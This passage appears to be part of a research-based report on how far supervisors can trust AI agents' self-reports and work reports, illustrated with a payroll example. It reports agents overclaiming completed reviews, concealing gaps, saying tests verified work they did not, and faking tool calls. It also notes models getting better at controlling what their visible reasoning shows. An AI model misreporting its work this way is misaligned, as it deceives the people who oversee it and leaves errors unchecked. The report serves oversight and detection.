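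The same researchers re-examined experiments in which models predict facts about their own internal states. In one, a model has a stored belief (France's capital is Paris), reads a text that contradicts it (Rome), and then must predict how strongly the stored belief held up inside it. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier that was given only the names "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's internal processing, was right 57% of the time, so predictions that looked like self-knowledge could be made from the question alone.

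Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, more directly addressed how an agent will behave, which is what a supervisor wants to know. They tested twelve model entries on nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure and breaking policy while using tools, and asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways in different situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

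| What Blandfort and Pawar used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
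| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself predicted its conduct no better than its account of AI agents in general. On two evaluations of whether agents follow policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, yet plain self-reports correlated with conduct at only 0.01 and 0.08. Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones. The only reliable effect of speaking as "I" was to make the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

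Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting that behaviour but also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. An agent that reports on a change in itself could have the same problem.

Asking a model about its state can change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi had eight models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 800 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the rating with a probe, a measurement taken directly from the model's activations. Where rating and probe were positively and significantly linked, the probe reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading from after it explained 13.6%. The question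 shifted the probe reading substantially, and so did an innocuous question about the length of the last reply.

The ratings also rose gradually over the ten turns, while the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell. The models were small and the states were emotional, so the result may not apply to a large commercial agent. But if a supervisor asks an agent every Friday, in one long conversation, to rate its independence out of ten, the ratings could easily rise because of the conversation itself rather than any change in the agent's independence.

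### Where the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement is about how to define "introspection", which no experiment will settle. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to identify the position. Three open models answered correctly 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Random injections of the same size did not produce this success. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a system that represents its own states as such, and point out that a simple threshold alarm could detect changes without doing that.

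Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that their models located best, and the results depended on how they labelled the positions. With the digits 0 to 9 in order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported "none" in 70% of the runs without an injection. With the same digits shuffled, it did so in only 13%, so it usually reported an injection when there wasn't one. The ability may be real, but it is too fragile for supervisors to rely on.

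Lindsey's result and Blandfort and Pawar's are easier to reconcile, because a model might sometimes detect a strong disturbance in its current processing and still have no information about its habits. "I have become more autonomous" is a claim about habits over several months, so Blandfort and Pawar's study is more directly relevant to it. None of these experiments tested that claim.

An experiment to test whether such a report reflects a real change would have to change an agent's actual autonomy on a known date in some runs but not others, while keeping its instructions identical. In other runs, the text would announce more freedom but nothing would change. An outsider with the same logs should try to predict the same things as the agent, to show whether the agent's predictions add any information. Researchers would then have to examine the inside of the model to see whether its conduct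 and its report have a common cause.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show in a narrow setting that a model's descriptions of how it chooses can come to match its actual choices. They trained a model to make purchases for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, but not to describe those preferences. Early in training, its choices followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, the descriptions matched the choices closely (0.83).

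Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, one accurate about itself and one not, and measured how much each model relied on the same internal components for choosing and describing. The similarity score averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. They could therefore distinguish the two groups without reading the models' output. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a commercial vendor's customers don't have, and nobody has shown that it works for claims about autonomy.

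### Measuring autonomy from outside

The clerk doesn't need any of this, because autonomy is how much an agent does without a human decision, and the agent's actions leave records. The agent should not be able to edit those records.

| Measure | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | Access lists of every connected system, with dates | Access that nobody meant to grant, like the missing check in the gym's booking system |
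| Actions taken without approval | The action log, set against the approvals | A busier month raises the count, so the share matters too |
| Time running unattended | Timestamps between human interventions | Slow software lengthens it, and a fast agent can do a lot of harm in two minutes |
| Task length | Finished tasks, by how long a skilled person would need | It reflects ability and the choice of tasks |

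The measures are most informative together. If the permissions are unchanged but the share of unapproved actions has doubled, either the agent has stopped asking for approval or somebody has stopped requiring it to ask. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically, which suggests that the second is common. In that case the agent is more autonomous because its supervisor requires less approval.

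Task length gets the most public attention, largely because of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

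In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. The individual figures are rough, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update also added work that requires judgement,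 where models are weaker. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading a ten-hour horizon as the time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a ten-hour task in two or three hours.

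The figure also does not mean that a company can safely delegate such a task. The agent fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, and METR's January note points out that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. The horizon also varies with the kind of work, and the same note puts it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

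METR's time horizon doesn't measure what an agent is permitted to do. An agent with a ten-hour horizon and read-only access to the timesheets has very little autonomy, while a crude script that releases wages every Friday without asking anyone has a good deal. METR also sets the tasks, specifies them fully and decides in advance what counts as success, so a good result shows that an agent can reach a difficult goal somebody gave it, but not that it tends to choose its own goals or to go on after the task is finished.

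Figures from real work are closer to what an operator needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark, and the forecasts built on it, greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in practice.

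That seems right as a warning against applying benchmark hours to office work. But OpenAI's figures still don't measure permission, because a success rate doesn't show what the agents had access to or who had approved that access.

Capability still matters to the clerk, because a better model can do more with the same access. If the vendor replaces the model, the company should reassess what the new one could do with the existing permissions.

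### Inspect and record

So the clerk should treat the September remark as a reason to investigate. Because some of the evidence may be gone by the next session, the clerk should first save the remark word for word, along with the conversation before it, the model version, the agent's tools and instructions, and the contents of its memory. Then the clerk can compare the current permissions with the ones the company last approved, and the share of unapproved actions with the share in spring.

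The comparison is possible only if someone kept the spring figures. The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so in September a company that keeps only the minimum has logs back to March. A company that wants to detect slow change should store a dated summary of permissions and approvals for longer.

Questioning the agent further is less useful than it seems. If the clerk does ask, it is better to use a new session than the one that produced the remark, and to ask about a checkable fact ("which payments did you release without approval in August?") rather than how independent the agent has become. The clerk still needs to check the answer against the log.

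If the records show no change, the clerk notes the probable cause of the agent's remark and need do nothing more. If they show an authorised change, the agent was right, and the company should make sure that its documentation reflects the change. An unauthorised change is a problem whether or not the agent mentioned it. For a high-risk system, it could also trigger the operator's duty to suspend use and report. A stray remark would hardly give the company reason to think that the system presents a risk, but an unexplained rise in unapproved payments might.

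A system's denial that it is becoming more autonomous deserves the same treatment as a claim that it is. Suppose the director, worried by the remark, asks the agent whether it has become more autonomous, and it answers that it still works strictly within its instructions. The question invites a reassuring answer, and the agent may also be wrong about itself. Lindsey's models sometimes denied an injection that was visibly affecting their words. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for itself in every subject, but the measured rates varied by subject.

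Most agents will never say they are becoming more autonomous, so the company can't rely on such remarks to prompt an inspection. It has to check permissions and approvals on a fixed date, whatever the agent says about itself.

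## How far can a supervisor rely on an agent's report of its work?

An agent's reports about its work should be more reliable than its reports about itself. The payroll agent does not need introspection to report accurately whether it has checked all 300 timesheets, because the results of its searches and file reads are in the text it is working from. The clerk also depends on these reports far more than on the agent's stray remarks about autonomy, since the clerk may read nothing else before approving the payslips.

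Agents often report work they have not done. The errors in their reports mostly overstate success, so a supervisor can't expect them to cancel out.

### Five reviews with planted defects

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' reports of their work with OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs. In each job, an agent had to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and state how it had scoped its review. The agents had working tools and access to every file, and each collection was small enough for any of the eight proprietary models to process at once. The researchers also planted defects that a careful reviewer should find, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

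| Review | What the agent had to deliver | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service's code | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a company's cloud set-up | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Whether to release a new version of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
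| Sprint planning | Which tasks a software team must do next, and why | 519 | 3 |

The twelve models were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (luna, terra and sol), Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four models with downloadable weights: GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model did every review 20 times, except Gemini, which refused the three that involved code, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

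Under a generous rule, a file counted as read if the output of any of the agent's tools included one line that occurred in no other file. A keyword search that returned only that line was enough, and so was a read by a subagent, a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of the job. A run was complete if every file counted as read. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports of the incomplete runs by what they disclosed.

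| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 622 of the 774 incomplete runs (80%), a reader of the report would not have learned that anything was missing. This rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59%, and highest for GPT-5.6-luna, at 96%. Within the Claude and GPT families, reports from more capable models were no more likely to show that a review was incomplete.

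Some of the claims were very inaccurate. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in full when it had seen text from only one. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them and missed a defect in one of those. GPT-5.6-terra made a subtler claim, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show an agent what is in it.

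Agents can do better than this and give reports that a supervisor could act on. In another proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said which groups they came from, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents whose reviews were complete. The figures pool easy and hard reviews, which may explain part of the difference. Detection was much more clearly linked to what the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review had gaps.

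A complete run wasn't necessarily thorough. The agent saw every line unique to its file in only 19.3% of all runs, and it missed about a third of the defects even in the complete runs.

These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. Using a model as judge is less of a problem than it may seem, because when it judged each of the 774 reports eight times, its eight verdicts agreed for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

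OverclaimBench doesn't cover the newest models. It did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, or any version of Gemini 4.

### What a clean report is worth

When an agent's report mentions no gaps in its review, how much more confident the supervisor should be that the review is complete depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a report is if the review is complete than if it isn't. If the ratio is 1, the report is no evidence at all.

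The counts from OverclaimBench give the second of those probabilities, 622 out of 774. They don't give the first, because Smyth and colleagues identified complete runs from the logs and had no reason to classify what those reports disclosed. Assume, in the agents' favour, that every complete run produced a clean report. Then:

Likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (622/774) ≈ 1.24

Before reading the report, a supervisor who knows only the overall results should put the chance of a complete review at 32%, because 366 of the 1,140 runs were complete. A clean report could have come from any of 988 runs, the 366 complete ones and the 622 that concealed a gap, so it raises the chance only slightly, to 37%.

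The ratio depends on that assumption, and would fall to 1.12 if one in ten complete runs had come with an unnecessary warning that something might be missing. An explicit claim to have read everything could be somewhat better evidence than silence about gaps. If every complete run had included that claim, it would raise the chance that a run was complete to 47%, since 409 incomplete runs included it too. The actual figure is lower because some agents with complete reviews never made the claim.

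The starting figure of 32% is also specific to these five jobs. Suppose the haulage company audits its payroll agent for a year and finds that it opens every timesheet in 95% of months. If the same likelihood ratio applies, a clean report raises the clerk's confidence from 95% to 96%. That confidence is justified, but almost all of it comes from the audits.

A more candid agent's reports would be much more useful, even if its work were no better. The table keeps the starting chance at 32% and changes only how often the agent conceals a gap.

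| Share of incomplete reviews with a clean report | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a review with a clean report is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the pooled result) | 1.24 | 37% |
| 50% | 2 | 49% |
| 20% | 5 | 70% |
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 2.5% | 40 | 95% |

On work this difficult, an agent could conceal only about one gap in 40 before its clean reports were less than 95% reliable. None of the twelve models came close to concealing so few. By the same calculation on each model's own runs, a clean report raises the chance that the review was complete from 39% to 52% for Opus 5, and from 22% to 23% for GPT-5.6-luna.

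Using more agents improves the work but not the reporting. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues had six of the models do the same five reviews, in 600 runs with subagents and 600 without. With subagents, the agents saw text from 97% of the files on average instead of 87%, and found 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of these with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%.

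When a supervisor requires subagents, the likelihood ratio of a clean report falls from 1.24 to 1.07, on the same assumption as before. The supervisor gets a better review but can learn even less from the final message. This may be because the main agent is reporting on reading it didn't do itself, though the experiment did not test this.

### Newer models and finished work

A review can be complete and still reach the wrong answer, and most supervisors care more about whether the job succeeded. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent had to build on its own earlier code. Hidden tests determined whether each step succeeded, and the researchers classified a sample of 2,157 final reports.

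The agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Overall, 35% of steps passed, compared with 43% of those reported complete with no shortcoming named.

The differences between models were large. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57% of its steps overall and 74% of those it reported as clean, so a clean report slightly more than doubled the odds that a step had passed. For Grok 4.7, the pass rate was 14% overall and 18% for steps with clean reports. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model exceeded 37%. Reports from the best newer models are therefore somewhat informative, but more than a quarter of Opus 5.5's clean reports still described failed work.

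Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stop when the public tests or their own tests pass. Tests that an agent writes reflect its own reading of the instructions, so work that follows a misreading still passes them. In a web layout task, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized one kind of element incorrectly. The public tests included 2 checks of that kind of layout, and the hidden tests included 22.

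*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed. In 35 of them the agent delivered a final report, and in all 35 reports it stated that it had verified every requirement. It had no access to the test that would determine whether it had succeeded, so it had checked its work against its own standard. When an agent reports that it has verified something, the supervisor should ask what it checked the work against.

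### Reports from real projects

Benchmarks can't show how often unfaithful reports reach people at work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. It compared each report's claims with the agent's records from before the report, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those 162 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim and 57 had three or more.

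"Unfaithful" here covers claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support. Some claims of the second kind may have been true. But the researchers kept reports with unresolved claims in the total, which could make the figure too low. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so results for company projects may differ.

To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into more than one category.

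- In 69.3%, the agent overstated its success. One reported "Done" after merging changes and passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the result to the wrong place, and it corrected this only after the user questioned the report.
- In 13.3%, it misreported an observation. An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". That line can appear even when the checker has found problems, and a later check found one.
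- In 12.4%, it gave a faulty technical explanation, such as a guess about the cause of a fault presented as an established fact.
- In 8.3%, it attached real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported a live service as healthy after a fix, when the health check had been run on the old version.

Most of these reports described a good deal of real work. This makes them harder to catch than pure invention, because a supervisor who checks whether the agent changed the code or ran the tests will find that it did.

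Once a user had objected, sorting out the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded computer time. The average was nearly 13 minutes because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during this work, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures cover only false claims that somebody noticed, and nobody has measured the effects of the unnoticed ones.

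The cases came from an earlier and larger study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found 16,118. Inaccurate reporting featured in 22.58% of these objections. Because this is a share of objections, it can't be compared directly with the 37.24% of reports. The two studies also share some data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

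Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of the objections between February 2025 and April 2026. Objections of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so the growing share doesn't mean that inaccurate reporting became more common. When the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents run from a command line, the rise was no longer statistically significant in either group.

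For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, and 10.3% of them concerned agents misreporting their own actions. In one, a user discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had. The percentage shows little about how common misreporting is, because users can't post about failures they don't notice, and the failures they posted about most were not the ones that users in a follow-up survey had met most often.

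The 73 experienced users in that survey rated misreported actions as relatively serious and hard to notice. They generally expected more serious types of failure to be harder to spot. If they are right, the complaints that Tang and colleagues counted leave out some of the worst cases.

### Error, overclaiming and lying

Suppose the payroll agent wrongly reports that all 300 timesheets match the rotas. It may have compared them with last month's rota by mistake, which is an error. It may have opened only 180 timesheets, in which case it has overclaimed and its own log contradicts the report. Or it may have concluded that 12 timesheets didn't match and still reported that all 300 did, which would be lying, if the word applies to an AI system at all.

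A supervisor can find the error by checking the correct rota and the overclaim by checking the log. To establish a lie, somebody has to know what the agent had concluded when it wrote the report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers who have only the log and a false report should record the question of honesty as inconclusive.

By this standard, OverclaimBench shows overclaiming in 409 runs. In another 213 runs, the agent said nothing false about its coverage but left out something the reader needed. The failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* show that many clean reports were wrong, but they don't separate honest mistakes from overclaims. The reports that Yang and colleagues studied include both.

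None of these studies establishes that an agent lied. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) call a claim of success a "lie" when a benchmark's own grader, rerun on the saved output, confirms that the agent failed. But they add that this shows only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was false.

The agent that saw one proof file and reported reading 240 may have made an innocent mistake, even though the evidence against its claim was in its own context and no person could make that mistake innocently. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to check. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the proof had contained it. It also stated that every step had a justification, which wasn't true of the faulty one. The model may have been describing the proof it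 expected rather than the one it had, and a false report of a full review could arise in the same way. The researchers offer this as an untested interpretation.

An agent's written reasoning is an incomplete check on what it concluded. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

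The clerk deciding whether to approve the payslips does not need to know which of the three has happened, because the timesheets are unchecked or wrong in every case, but the cause matters for preventing a repeat. A better rota file would fix the error, and an automatic count of opened timesheets would expose the overclaim. An agent that knowingly misreported its findings would be a more serious problem, because its answers to further questions would be suspect too.

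### What developers disclose

Developers publish some figures on overclaiming in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found when the model was used for coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives scores for false completion claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them, which fits the result of the delegation experiment.

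An operator can't take a low rate of dishonesty on a developer's test as the rate for its own work. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the Fable 5 card, puts the model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and concealed the gap in 40 of them. The two results needn't conflict, because the tests measure different things, and Fable 5 may summarise code far more honestly than its predecessor.

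OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to automated graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They suspect that the rest of training still rewards models for appearing to finish the work, though OverclaimBench did not test this. If graders see only a persuasive summary, a model that admits to a gap may score lower than one that doesn't.

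Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions given to an agent before it starts work, and the operator usually writes at least part of it. An operator that tells its agent always to sound positive about progress may therefore be making the reports it receives less reliable.

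### Using a report without relying on it

An operator could argue, with good reason, that a report doesn't have to be trustworthy to be useful. It shows the supervisor where to look, and someone can check its claims against the records.

An agent's reports of problems are much more reliable than its reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of coding agents with the records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If the payroll agent reports that it couldn't open 14 timesheets, the clerk should normally believe it and find them.

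Specific claims are easy to check, and agents can produce them if the operator asks. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state the version of the work each claim concerns, the conditions under which the agent tested it, the record that supports it and what remains untested. "All timesheets checked" would become "compared 286 timesheets with the September rota, version 3; could not open 14". Yang and colleagues have not tested whether this changes what supervisors decide, but a clerk can at least see what would prove the more specific report wrong.

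Software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it whether it could find any. The detector was tested on the kind of public coding sessions it was designed for, so a company would have to test it again on payroll work.

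Checking a report again can help even without new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), agents controlling robots claimed completion in 82.1% of failed attempts with Claude Code and 70.9% with OpenAI's Codex. A separate model that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% and 80.9% of these false claims respectively. Asking the original agent to reconsider may also help. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored the internal activity of three small open models and prompted them to audit themselves when it signalled a risk. This cut false completion reports by 40.6% on average. Here too, a commercial vendor's customers usually lack the access this monitoring requires.

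The operator's reply is weak because a report directs a reader's attention only to what it mentions. In the release check, Opus 5 missed a defect in a file it had never opened, and nothing in its report would have led a reader to that file. A supervisor who checks every sentence of a report against the log can still overlook whatever the agent left out.

The supervisor therefore needs a list of the work from a source other than the agent. The haulage company's personnel records show that there should be 300 timesheets. A simple script can compare those records with the payroll system's access log to find any timesheets the agent never opened. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage in much the same way, without relying on an AI model's judgement. This comparison won't show whether the agent understood what it opened, so somebody still has to recheck a sample of the timesheets by hand.

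The agent must also be unable to alter the records. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Matching a report to a transcript proves little if the agent could tamper with both. The payroll system's own log is better evidence, provided the agent has no permission to edit it.

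## How well can people supervise agents?

Even with good independent records, a person has to do part of the checking and decide whether to release the payslips. Competent, trained people can do this work badly, and psychologists had explained why long before AI agents existed.

### What automation takes away

The classic explanation comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants. (Bainbridge uses "operator" for the person at the controls, who would be the supervisor in the terms used here.)

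The argument starts with a designer who automates as much of a plant as possible because people are slow and make mistakes. This leaves people with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than running the plant by hand was, because by then something has usually gone wrong.

Automation takes away the practice that people need to control a process themselves. An experienced worker can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so after a long time watching, the experienced worker may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of the process also fades, and people gain it much more by acting on the process and seeing what happens than in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them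 by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Automation also takes away people's awareness of the process they supervise. Someone who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state and of what should happen next. Building that picture takes time, and some workers came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who has only been watching lacks that picture when they have to act in an emergency.

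Supervisors may struggle to stay attentive even if they only have to watch and call an expert. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making people write down readings doesn't help much, because they can copy a number without taking it in.

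A deeper problem arises if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The supervisor then has no better standard to judge those decisions by and can only ask whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". So the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training their supervisors.

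Reaction speed and manual control matter much less for a payroll clerk than for a power station operator, because the clerk can safely take an hour to work out why one driver's overtime looks odd. But knowledge matters at least as much, because a clerk who hasn't calculated a payslip for two years may have only a vague idea of what a wrong one looks like.

### Accepting a wrong answer

"Complacency" can mean several different problems. A clerk with automation bias accepts the agent's overtime total even though the timesheet on the desk contradicts it. A clerk who has lost the skill to check overtime may read every request carefully and still miss that the total is wrong. A clerk with approval fatigue has clicked "approve" 150 times today and no longer reads the requests; rest would help with this problem but not the other two.

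In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They consider this broader than automation bias, which concerns particular errors, but their experiments measure something very close to automation bias.

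In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong.

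These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also made people more confident (77% on average, versus 65% for those working alone), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. An operator therefore shouldn't judge how well supervisors are checking by asking how confident they feel.

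In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but they still followed more than half.

The puzzles are a hard test, since many people choose the tempting wrong answer even without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, far more often than an agent that a company would keep using. A more reliable agent would give wrong advice less often, but supervisors would also have less reason to expect it.

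People's expectations of a system affect how they supervise it, even when they are looking straight at the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo in which 106 drivers had to supervise a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

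Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers hadn't understood that they needed to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* likewise found that drivers in a simulator responded to hazards significantly later under hands-off automation than when driving themselves. A clerk has more time than a driver, but a record of which payslips the clerk opened, like a record of whether a driver's eyes were on the road, wouldn't show whether the clerk understood that they needed to act.

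### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the payroll agent sends the clerk 400 approval requests a day. If the clerk spends 20 seconds on each, the work takes 2.2 hours. That fits into a working day, but 20 seconds is barely enough to open a timesheet. At two minutes each, the work takes 13.3 hours, which is longer than a working day.

If the clerk has two hours a day for this and each request needs two minutes, the agent can ask only 60 times a day. The company has to handle the other 340 requests another way or hire more people. If it does neither, it has in effect decided that 18 seconds per request is enough.

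Many users respond by turning approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval does no harm, so they don't prove that these users made a bad choice.

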